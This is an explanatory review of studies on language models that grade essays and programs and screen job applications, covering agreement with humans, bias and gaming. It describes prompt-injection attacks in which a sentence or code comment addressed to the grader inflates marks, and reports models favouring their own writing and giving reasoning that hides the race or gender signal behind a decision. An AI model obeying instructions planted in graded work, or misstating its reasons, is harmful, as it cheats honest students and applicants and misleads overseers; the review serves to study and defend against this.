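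The clearest example comes from Estonia, which plans to move its national school-leaving exams onto computers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 781 grade 9 essays and 764 grade 12 essays from a trial of these exams in spring 2024. Two people had marked each essay. GPT and Gemini models then marked the essays on nine criteria, such as argument, vocabulary and punctuation, with a separate request for each criterion. Each criterion was worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 27.

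GPT-4.1 graded ordinary grade 9 essays fairly well. Its average total was 1.7 points above the human average of 16.1, and its totals typically differed from the two human markers' average by 2.9 points. About two-thirds of its totals fell within the range of the human marks.

The researchers then picked 100 of these essays at random, added one sentence telling the grader to award full marks, and had GPT-4.1 mark them again. The prompt was simple and had no protection against such instructions. The essays gained 6.43 points on average, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

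If the 100 essays were typical, GPT-4.1 had originally given them about 17.8 points, leaving 9.2 to gain, and the added sentence gained about 70% of those. The average gain was 24% of the whole scale, compared with 4% for the stock phrase in the GPT-5 study. GPT-4.1's reasonable agreement with human markers did not reveal this weakness, because none of the original essays tested for it.

Karjus and colleagues describe this experiment as "not a systematic analysis". They tried one sentence, one prompt and one model, from April 2025. They added the sentence themselves after the exam, so the experiment doesn't show that any student has done this. But Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* and found that graders remained vulnerable even with existing defences in place.

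Karjus and colleagues suggest telling the model to ignore any commands in the essay and having people check the marks. Someone who reads the same text as the model will probably notice a sentence addressed to the grader. Comparing the human's mark with the model's is a weaker check. Estonia's grade 12 exam uses a third marker when the first two differ by more than 30%. If this means 30% of the scale, the limit on a 27-point scale is 8.1 points, which is more than a gain of 6.43. A student whose result was the average of a human mark and a GPT-4.1 mark would then keep about 3.2 extra points.

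Students may not need hidden instructions to get high marks if they can submit a model's writing. GPT-4.1 gave full marks to 19 of 20 grade 12 essays that it had written, although no human marked the essays to check whether they deserved them.

### Do repairs still stop only the known trick?

ETS gave e-rater a flag for repetition, but the flag did not catch BABEL essays. The BERT-based scorer had a similar weakness. Its developers prepared it for shuffled and off-topic essays, and it did worst on nonsense.

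Training a scorer on examples of cheating has had mixed results. Kabra and colleagues retrained scorers on altered essays with suitably reduced marks, but this helped only slightly. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, had more success with graders of short answers in medical education. They identified three ways to game these graders, and training on answers that used them made the graders harder to fool.

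The best evidence from a real exam comes from the Pearson Test of English, which people take to qualify for jobs, university places or residence in another country. Some candidates memorise a template, an essay with gaps for words about the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares each essay with known templates. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that experts considered heavily templated, with no false alarms.

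After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it caught fell steadily. Recent essays and social media showed that candidates had switched to new templates rather than given them up. People on online forums were saying that the "algorithm had changed". Each update to the detector brought a jump in detections and then another decline. Pearson has not released the percentages, so the size of these swings is unknown.

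The detector still did some good. Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't get a high score and that they must answer the question in correct English. A fix that stops only known templates can make cheating harder, even if some cheating continues.

Human readers also had trouble with templates, often giving one the benefit of the doubt at first and recognising it only after reading nearly the same words in several essays.

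### The gaming prediction for written answers

The gaming prediction's main claim is that people can target whatever a language model relies on, and this is true for some graders. The strongest support comes from hidden instructions, which exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it grades. They also take less effort than padding an essay or learning rare words. In the Estonian experiment, one sentence raised the mark of every essay.

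Most of the old tricks failed on the one recent grader that researchers tested thoroughly. This is consistent with the prediction, which allowed for language models having different weaknesses from e-rater. It is still an improvement for students who write in good faith, because they no longer have to compete with classmates who repeat themselves to raise their scores.

The evidence that each repair stops only one trick is good for e-rater and the Pearson exam, but weaker for language-model graders. Acuity's system is the best counterexample. It resisted both repetition and restatement, apparently without separate defences, because it looks for what the student proposes to do, and repeating a proposal adds nothing. This suggests that choosing better things to measure can protect against several tricks. It may not protect against instructions to the grader, since a language model still has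 to read the answer to identify what the student proposes. Walsh and Ivan did not test such instructions.

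## Language models grading students' code

Researchers can check an essay grader only against marks given by people. They can also check a code grader by running the student's program on inputs with known answers (a test suite) and seeing whether the output is right. The test result doesn't depend on how the program looks or how well the student writes English.

Tests don't determine the whole mark, though. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Java exam answer meant to read a list of cricket players from a file. One line used invalid Java to create a list, so the program would not have compiled and would have failed every test. The human graders gave the answer 8 out of 9 because the other eight steps were right. Tests also don't measure whether a program is sensibly designed or readable to another person.

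When a grader runs a student's program, it can measure correctness directly, so essay-scoring research would predict few errors there. It would predict the same kinds of errors as in essay scoring on readability, design and partial credit, which the grader has to judge. Many language-model graders only read the code and predict what it would do, so they have to judge correctness too.

### The same answers in different English

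Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, compared essays, mathematics and programming directly. They wrote 20 good answers in each subject and rewrote each one in three ways: with grammar errors, in informal language (one maths answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The 180 rewritten answers were meant to have the same content as the originals.

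Two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt included instructions not to take off marks for grammar, spelling, style or informal language. The table shows how many points the rewritten answers lost on average:

| Subject and change | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Essays, non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
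| Essays, grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, largest loss | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Programming, largest loss | 0.05 at most | 0.20 at most |

(The programming figures are upper limits that follow from each model's overall average, because Jadhav and colleagues give exact figures for only some comparisons.)

All six losses on essays were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal essays also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so nearly every essay lost about two points. The instructions to ignore style didn't remove the penalty. They may have reduced it, but the experiment had no run without them for comparison.

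Outside essays, the only significant effect was in mathematics, where Qwen scored answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 lower. With 12 comparisons across mathematics and programming, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

The older research would predict this pattern, but the programming result is a weak test of it because the rewriting changed only the English in the answers, not the programs. The result shows that the models could overlook clumsy English when the code was right, but not that they would overlook odd variable names or that good presentation couldn't raise the mark of a wrong program. The small penalties in mathematics are also weak evidence, because the models could barely tell a 7 from a 10 there and their marks had almost no correlation with the researchers' own.

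The essay result has limits too. The dataset was small, the researchers wrote the answers themselves, and they tested only two models. Slang can also make an argument less precise, so some of the penalty may have been for content. No independent readers marked the rewritten essays, so we don't know whether people with the same instructions would have done better.

### Agreement with instructors

The results on real programming work range from almost no agreement to better agreement than between two people.

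*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) used 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course for cognitive science students. Teachers had given each answer 1 for correct, 0.5 for almost correct or 0 for incorrect. Eighteen models, the newest available in August 2025, marked the same answers after working out their own solutions. All of them were harsher than the teachers, whose average mark was 0.73.

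Jukiewicz measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, like QWK, falls when two graders' averages differ. The fourth column estimates what the agreement would have been if each model's average had matched the teachers':

| Model | Average mark | Agreement with teachers | With equal averages | Agreement with the models' most common mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
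| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fairly old model, appears to be the best grader only because it was the most lenient. Apart from GPT-4.1 nano, the models in the table were about equally good at telling better answers from worse ones.

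The models agreed with each other far more than with the teachers. As with the British coursework, the models may have shared a bias, or the teachers may have been too generous. The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers, and GPT-5 gave full marks to 30%. The course defined a correct answer as one that runs as expected and meets all the test conditions. Running the programs would therefore show which figure was closer to the share of correct answers, but Jukiewicz compared only the marks.

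Including tests in the grader doesn't guarantee agreement with human markers either. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) combined tests with a language model in an engineering course. On 79 submissions, the system's marks averaged 60 and the human marks averaged 81. The correlation between them was −0.18, which was not significant.

A rubric written for the specific problem can bring a model's marks much closer to human marks. Pathak and colleagues had language models mark 150 submissions from a practice website. The models' marks correlated with human marks at 0.56 with a general rubric and at 0.83 with a rubric written for each problem. The human graders had used the problem-specific rubrics themselves, which gave those rubrics an advantage. On 80 answers to the Java exam, the two kinds of rubric did equally well (0.90).

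How GPT-4o mini applied the rubric also mattered on the Java exam. Its marks correlated with the human ones at 0.91 when it received the whole rubric at once. When it judged one step at a time, the correlation fell to 0.74 and its marks were on average 11.5 points too low out of 35.

### Graders that matched people, and an instruction that broke them

The strongest results come from two exams in Saudi Arabia. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used the work of 570 students in computer vision and 1,038 in machine learning. Two people independently marked each student's exam. On the computer vision exam, marked out of 35, their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Gemini 3 Flash's totals differed from the average of the two by 1.64 points.

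An average is easier to match than one grader's scores, so Habibullah and colleagues also compared each model with the two graders separately. Gemini 3 Flash was 0.54 points closer to a human grader than the humans were to each other. GPT-5.5 was about as close as the humans were to each other, and Claude Opus 5 was 1.13 points further away.

None of these models ran the students' code, so they had to guess whether each program worked. This became a problem when the researchers added a short instruction to be harsh, which included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the computer vision exam, the instruction raised the average error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models to at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5's error rose only from 2.43 to 4.43, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

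The harm came from the instructions to withhold credit, and replacing the word "harsh" with "fair" made little difference. On the machine learning exam, the same instructions made seven of the 17 open-weight models more accurate, because those models had been too generous. A teacher who tried the instructions on that exam alone might have thought they were an improvement.

Training on marked work solved most of the problem. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 marked answers from both exams. On new students' work, all five matched the human graders at least as closely as another person would have. After this training, the harsh instruction changed their average error by at most 0.32 points.

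A model can also give the same work different marks each time it grades it. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four models each mark 23 students' homework five times. The homework was notebooks, which combine code, charts and written explanation. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of students the same total every time, but GPT-5 did so for only 13%, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to a setting that makes GPT-4.1's output less random but wasn't available in their version of GPT-5.

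They also compared the system with staff marks on 171 older submissions from nine lab tests. GPT-4.1's totals correlated with the staff's at 0.73 to 0.98, but the average error ranged from 4% to 20% of the maximum mark across the tests. The test with the 20% error still had a correlation of 0.93.

### A comment that changes the verdict

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grader responds to what a program does or to how it looks, which none of these comparisons shows. The study used 2,000 programs submitted to beginners' programming contests, half of them correct and half incorrect. The researchers removed all the comments, which are notes to human readers that the computer ignores. They then made changes that didn't affect what the programs did, and asked language models whether each program was correct.

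One contest problem asks how many power strips with *A* sockets each it takes to turn one socket into at least *B*. These two programs are a shortened version of one that people wrote for it:

```python
a, b = map(int, input().split())
extra = b - a
if extra < 0:
    print(0)
else:
    print(1 + -(-extra // (a - 1)))
```

```python
# correct code
qzWv, kTbx = map(int, input().split())
RmpL = kTbx - qzWv
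if RmpL < 0:
    print(0)
else:
    print(1 + -(-RmpL // (qzWv - 1)))
```

The programs do exactly the same thing, and both are wrong. If each strip has four sockets and you need three sockets, they print 0, but you need one strip. Both would fail a test with those numbers.

In the study, the model rejected the original program but accepted it when the researchers added the comment "correct code". It also accepted the program when the only change was replacing the variable names with random letters. In its explanation of the version with the comment, the model wrote that the answer should be 1 where the program prints 0, but still judged the program correct.

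Conversely, the model rejected a correct program after the researchers added a comment saying a novice had written it. The model's feedback was to replace the expression "− 1 + 5" with "+ 4".

The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs:

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92% | 49% |
| Random variable names | 87% | 45% |
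| Comment that an expert wrote it | 85% | 39% |
| Function that the program never uses | 78% | 33% |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 80% | 29% |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | 61% | 18% |

The comment "correct code" and the misleading comments had the largest effects. They mostly changed how strict GPT-4o was. In every row, its acceptance rate was 43 to 51 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones, so it remained about as good at telling them apart. A student with a wrong program still benefits if a comment makes the grader more lenient.

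Padding Python programs with eight unused functions made them more than five times as long and raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 37% to 53%.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases and work through them, without running the code, before giving its verdict. The "correct code" comment then raised the share of wrong programs it accepted by 7 points instead of 12, but its overall accuracy fell from 72% to 67%. Running the tests would have removed the effect, because comments and the choice of variable names don't change what a program does.

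### The three predictions for code

The prediction that students can game the grader has good support for models that judge correctness by reading code. The tricks are as simple as those that worked on e-rater, and the power-strip example shows that a model can detect a fault without acting on it. But Moon and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and only on verdicts of correct or incorrect. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models or with partial credit. Hidden instructions are a separate risk, though six kinds failed to raise the marks GPT-4.1 gave in Hajizada and colleagues' system, which has defences against them.

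A test suite stops all of Moon and colleagues' tricks, and any new comment a student might think of. But a student who knows the tests can write a program that just prints the expected answers.

The evidence on the divergence prediction is mixed. The lab test with a correlation of 0.93 and a 20% error supports it. Gemini 3 Flash's results on the computer vision exam count against it, because its marks were neither too high nor too low on average, and its remaining errors were mostly on weak exams, where the human graders also disagreed more. However, these results are for total marks, and none of the studies compared errors on correctness with errors on readability or design, so that contrast is still largely untested.

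The subgroup prediction is also untested for code that students wrote themselves. The closest evidence comes from *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026), in which participants had a language model write their code. Other models then approved the code in 70.6% of reviews for women and 62.9% for men, although the programs passed tests at similar rates. The difference was statistically significant across 1,067 reviews, but these covered only 97 programs, so a few unusual programs could have produced it.

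Researchers could test this prediction more cleanly with code than with essays. They could compare marks for students from different groups whose programs pass the same tests, without assuming that human graders had treated both groups fairly.

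## Language models screening job applications

A language model that screens job applications is harder to check than one that grades essays or code. Researchers can check an essay grader against human marks and a code grader by running the code, but employers rarely score every résumé and never find out how the people they rejected would have done in the job. Researchers therefore change one thing in a résumé, such as the name or the wording, and see whether the model's decision changes. A few researchers have compared models' scores with what later happened to real applicants.

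### Models choosing between their own summaries and people's

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour their own writing. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models became common. Each included a short summary of the candidate. The researchers removed the summary and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. They then showed the same model both summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and asked which candidate was stronger.

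Xu and colleagues define self-preference as the difference between how often a model chooses its own summary and how often it chooses the human one. If it chooses its own with probability $p$, this is

$$p-(1-p) = 2p-1$$

A self-preference of 82% means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. Before any adjustment, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26% to 98%.

A model may simply write better summaries than most applicants do. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues used a regression that adjusted for features such as length, tone, long words and similarity to the rest of the résumé. These are some of the adjusted results:

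| Model | Self-preference | How often it would choose its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | 49% |

The researchers also paid people to compare pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these people preferred the human-written ones. But only three people judged each kind of pair, and each saw 30 pairs.

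The two summaries often contained different facts. In one example, the applicant's own summary describes a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version mentions a degree, two languages, office software and several previous jobs, all of which appear elsewhere in the résumé. The prompt's criteria for the stronger candidate were "relevance, skills, and experience", so choosing GPT-4o's version was reasonable. Adjusting for similarity to the résumé removes only part of this advantage.

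A second version of the experiment deals with the problem better by having the models reword the applicant's own summary, with instructions to keep the qualifications the same. Self-preference was lower but persisted, and it was still above 90% for some models, so wording alone can determine which summary a model prefers.

"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for this, because the models seem to favour machine-written summaries in general. The adjusted preferences were much weaker when the three models compared their own summaries with each other's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. When human judgments were the measure of quality, no model significantly favoured its own summaries over another model's. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback on students' work, mentions research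 that calls this general preference familiarity bias, because it persists when a different model does the judging.

### The effect on a shortlist, and two remedies

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In every run, a model chose four of ten résumés. Five had summaries written by humans, and the other five were the same résumés with summaries written by the model. A neutral model would choose two of each on average. Depending on the occupation, the résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

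If these figures are ratios, the model's own summaries took 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. If they are differences in percentage points, which is how the study uses "more likely" elsewhere, the advantage was larger. The test is close to a worst case, because half of the candidates used the same model as the employer and the other half used none.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumé and to judge only the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the model and two very small Llama models. The last row of the table shows the calculated result of replacing the small models with two coin tosses.

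| Self-preference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| Vote with two coin tosses | 41% | 40% | 36% |

In a majority vote between the model and two coin flips, the model's choice loses only when both coins land against it, which happens 25% of the time. This halves any preference the model has, but it also halves the model's advantage over chance at picking the better of two candidates. One of the small Llama models had shown almost no preference either way, so much of the improvement from voting may come from adding noise. The instruction avoids this loss of accuracy, but it worked well for only one of the three models.

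### Which features the models reward

Rewording a summary doesn't make a candidate better at the job, so if it raises their chances, the model is relying on a proxy, as e-rater did when it gave credit for rare words. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) looked for that proxy in cover letters. Eleven models each wrote letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the letter alone, the CV alone or both.

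Similarity to the job advertisement raised a letter's score most, with nearly three times the effect of readability, the next strongest feature. Together, the measurable features explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as knowing which model had written each letter. The evaluators could therefore have produced these scores while rarely recognising a particular model's writing, including their own.

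GPT-4o mini's letters resembled the advertisements most closely. They scored 0.44 points above the average for the same candidates when evaluators saw only the letters, but 0.05 points below it when evaluators also saw the CVs. The evaluators seem to have judged suitability by similarity to the advertisement when they lacked better evidence.

The largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 once evaluators had the CV. For comparison, stronger candidates' CVs scored an average of 2.25 points higher than weaker candidates' CVs. The drop suggests that the results of Xu and colleagues, whose models saw only summaries, overstate the advantage when a model reads the whole résumé. Pagan and colleagues tested no human-written letters, so their results can't be used to estimate by how much.

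A small advantage for one applicant can still keep another off a shortlist. In the worst combination, 25 strong candidates wrote their letters with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The difference between the letters pushed 1.8 of the strong candidates out of the top 25. Random variation in the scores pushed out about two more, even when everyone used the same model.

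Models may also reward a confident tone. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored pairs of interview answers that had equivalent content but differed in how cautiously the candidate spoke. The models consistently gave the confident versions higher scores.

A label alone can affect how a model judges a candidate. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) labelled candidates as aligned with either the judging model or a competitor. Versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured candidates on their own side more when the researchers truthfully told them which model they were. Real résumés rarely include such a label.

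### Marks for model-written essays

Teachers who use a language model to mark essays face a similar problem, because some students will submit a language model's writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites one study which found that language-model scorers tend to rate GPT-written text above human-written text, and another which found that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Language models' own writing usually has low perplexity.

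In the Estonian exam study, GPT-4.1 gave nearly all of its own essays the full 27 points. It gave the students' essays an average of 18.2, almost nine points lower but still above the human markers' average of 13.95. Karjus and colleagues had no human marks for GPT-4.1's essays, so the higher scores it gave them could reflect bias, better essays or both.

People may well rate such essays highly too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by language models and six by students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher, and all of them got full marks for spelling from all three readers. The student essays scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on those qualities.

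Six student essays are too few to show how students compare with models in general. The readers also scored these essays after an earlier phase in which they had learned which essays came from models, although these had no labels. Still, the result shows why a high mark for a model-written essay isn't evidence of self-preference unless it can be compared with human marks for the same essay.

### Swapping the names

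Most researchers who study hiring bias vary the applicant's name. Economists developed the method by sending employers made-up applications that were identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans. In the largest recent experiment of this kind, with about 83,000 applications to big American companies, the response rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black names than for white names.

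The first audits of language models gave conflicting results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises those from 2024. In one, models writing hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the prompt. Others found a preference for White female-sounding names, or a bias against men. The models in these studies are long out of date.

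Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the economists' experiment on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model saw one applicant at a time for an entry-level job and answered yes or no to a phone interview. The researchers compared 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white, and 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. The table shows the gaps for six models in percentage points:

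| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and the largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B.

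Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations. There is good evidence that the later models have no pro-white gap, but the older generation consists of a single model.

### Realistic details and larger gaps

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. With simple prompts that warned the model not to discriminate, the gaps were close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, and Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. Across the models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

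The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included a description of Meta and the models answered yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) Removing all mention of diversity from the description of Meta made little difference.

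The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender signal differed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. They measured how a model's internal activity differed on average between groups, then set the part that differed to the midpoint between the groups for every applicant. This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in all cases and usually to under 1. An employer can only do this with a model whose internal workings it can access.

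### Why the audits disagree

Estimates of the size of name bias differ partly because the gap in acceptance rates depends on how many candidates the model accepts. Suppose a name shifts a model's rating of a candidate by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts half of all candidates, this changes the acceptance rate by about 4 points. If it accepts 99%, the same bias changes the rate by only 0.3 points, because few candidates are near the cut-off. A small gap may therefore mean that a model treats names almost equally, or that it accepts or rejects nearly everyone.

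The direction of gender bias can depend on whether the model is scoring résumés or estimating salaries. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) had five models score Japanese résumés, and those with women's names got 0.16 points more on average than those with men's. The preference was clear for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and all five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

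DeepSeek's models favoured women in the American callbacks and the Japanese scores, but men in the salary estimates. A salary estimate partly predicts what employers pay, and men earn more on average, so a model could give men higher figures without rating them as better candidates.

The salary study also changed the description of the candidate, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. The researchers separated the effects of wording and stated sex on 300 résumés. When the wording was the same for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four playing a senior expert. The typically male wording raised it in all four models in both roles.

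The comparison group also matters. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés that had names with the same résumés without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a name from any of three racial groups than with no name. A Claude model scored two well-qualified candidates higher with a name from any of the three groups. Either result could look like racial bias in a study that compared only Black names with no name.

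### Résumés without names

Employers can remove names, but other details may still reveal an applicant's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for real jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women.

The 18 models in the study tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men and to rank Indian and Malay candidates lowest. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked groups averaged six to seven percentage points, whether the models compared two résumés or scored each one separately. Asking the models for an explanation did not reliably reduce the gap.

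The format did affect the results for gender. When models scored résumés separately, the male versions ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons, the Indian and Malay women ranked above the men. *Beyond the Name* (2026), another audit of nameless résumés, raises the question of whether comparing résumés in pairs measures discrimination or a side effect of how the model has to answer.

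Languages were the main clue to ethnicity. In another test of four models, the résumés differed only in the languages listed, and the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often. Tan and colleagues treated this as bias because they had excluded jobs that required a particular language. But about three-quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese, so a human recruiter might also consider Mandarin useful. The study had no recruiters' decisions for comparison.

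Graduation dates can reveal age. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after the training that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant. After that training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction.

The same training made the models' decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because the models also became better at matching skills to jobs. But if all the models underrate an applicant, applying to an employer that uses a different model from among them won't help.

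### Comparisons with real hiring decisions

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models' résumé scores with what happened to the real applicants. The study used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed from the résumés. It counted a candidate as successful if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job.

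The best language models would score a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. Match Score, a model trained on hiring data, would do so 85% of the time. All the researchers who made this comparison work for Eightfold, the company that makes Match Score. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, its accuracy would partly reflect its influence on their decisions.

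The study also compared the share of each racial group that scored at or above the median. By an American rule of thumb, each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. GPT-4o's rates were 76.6% for Asian candidates, 68.5% for white, 65.9% for Black and 59.3% for Native American candidates. The Native American rate was 0.77 of the Asian rate, just below the four-fifths limit. Match Score's lowest ratio was 0.96.

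These results don't conflict with the name-swap audits. GPT-4o wasn't given the names here, so the gaps must come from other differences between the résumés. The four-fifths rule doesn't account for whether those differences were relevant to the job. A better test would compare scores among candidates from different groups who had the same outcome, though those outcomes could reflect recruiters' bias.

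An interview or an offer is a recruiter's decision and doesn't show how well someone did the job. Language models' ability to predict job performance is largely untested, and testing it would be difficult because employers only see how the people they hire perform.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over automated screening is against Workday, an American company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

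In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims against Workday, Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

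The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't decide whether the software discriminated against anyone. The news reports call the system an algorithm or AI screening software, and none of them calls it a language model. Mobley sued in 2023, when employers were only beginning to try chatbots, so older software probably made most of the decisions at issue. The case may settle who is responsible for automated screening, but it is not evidence of how language models treat applicants.

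### The three predictions for hiring

The prediction that applicants can game the screening has good support when a model sees only a summary or a cover letter. Applicants can raise their chances by having a language model reword what they wrote or bring it closer to the job advertisement. Unlike a BABEL essay, the result makes sense and may be easier to read, so some of the gain is deserved. Giving the model the whole CV reduces the advantage, and it should also help against similar tricks because the CV contains better evidence.

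Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in résumé text that a person won't notice. None of these hiring studies tested this. The closest evidence is the Estonian experiment, in which one added sentence raised the mark of every essay. Removing names from résumés wouldn't prevent this, because the model would still read the hidden instructions.

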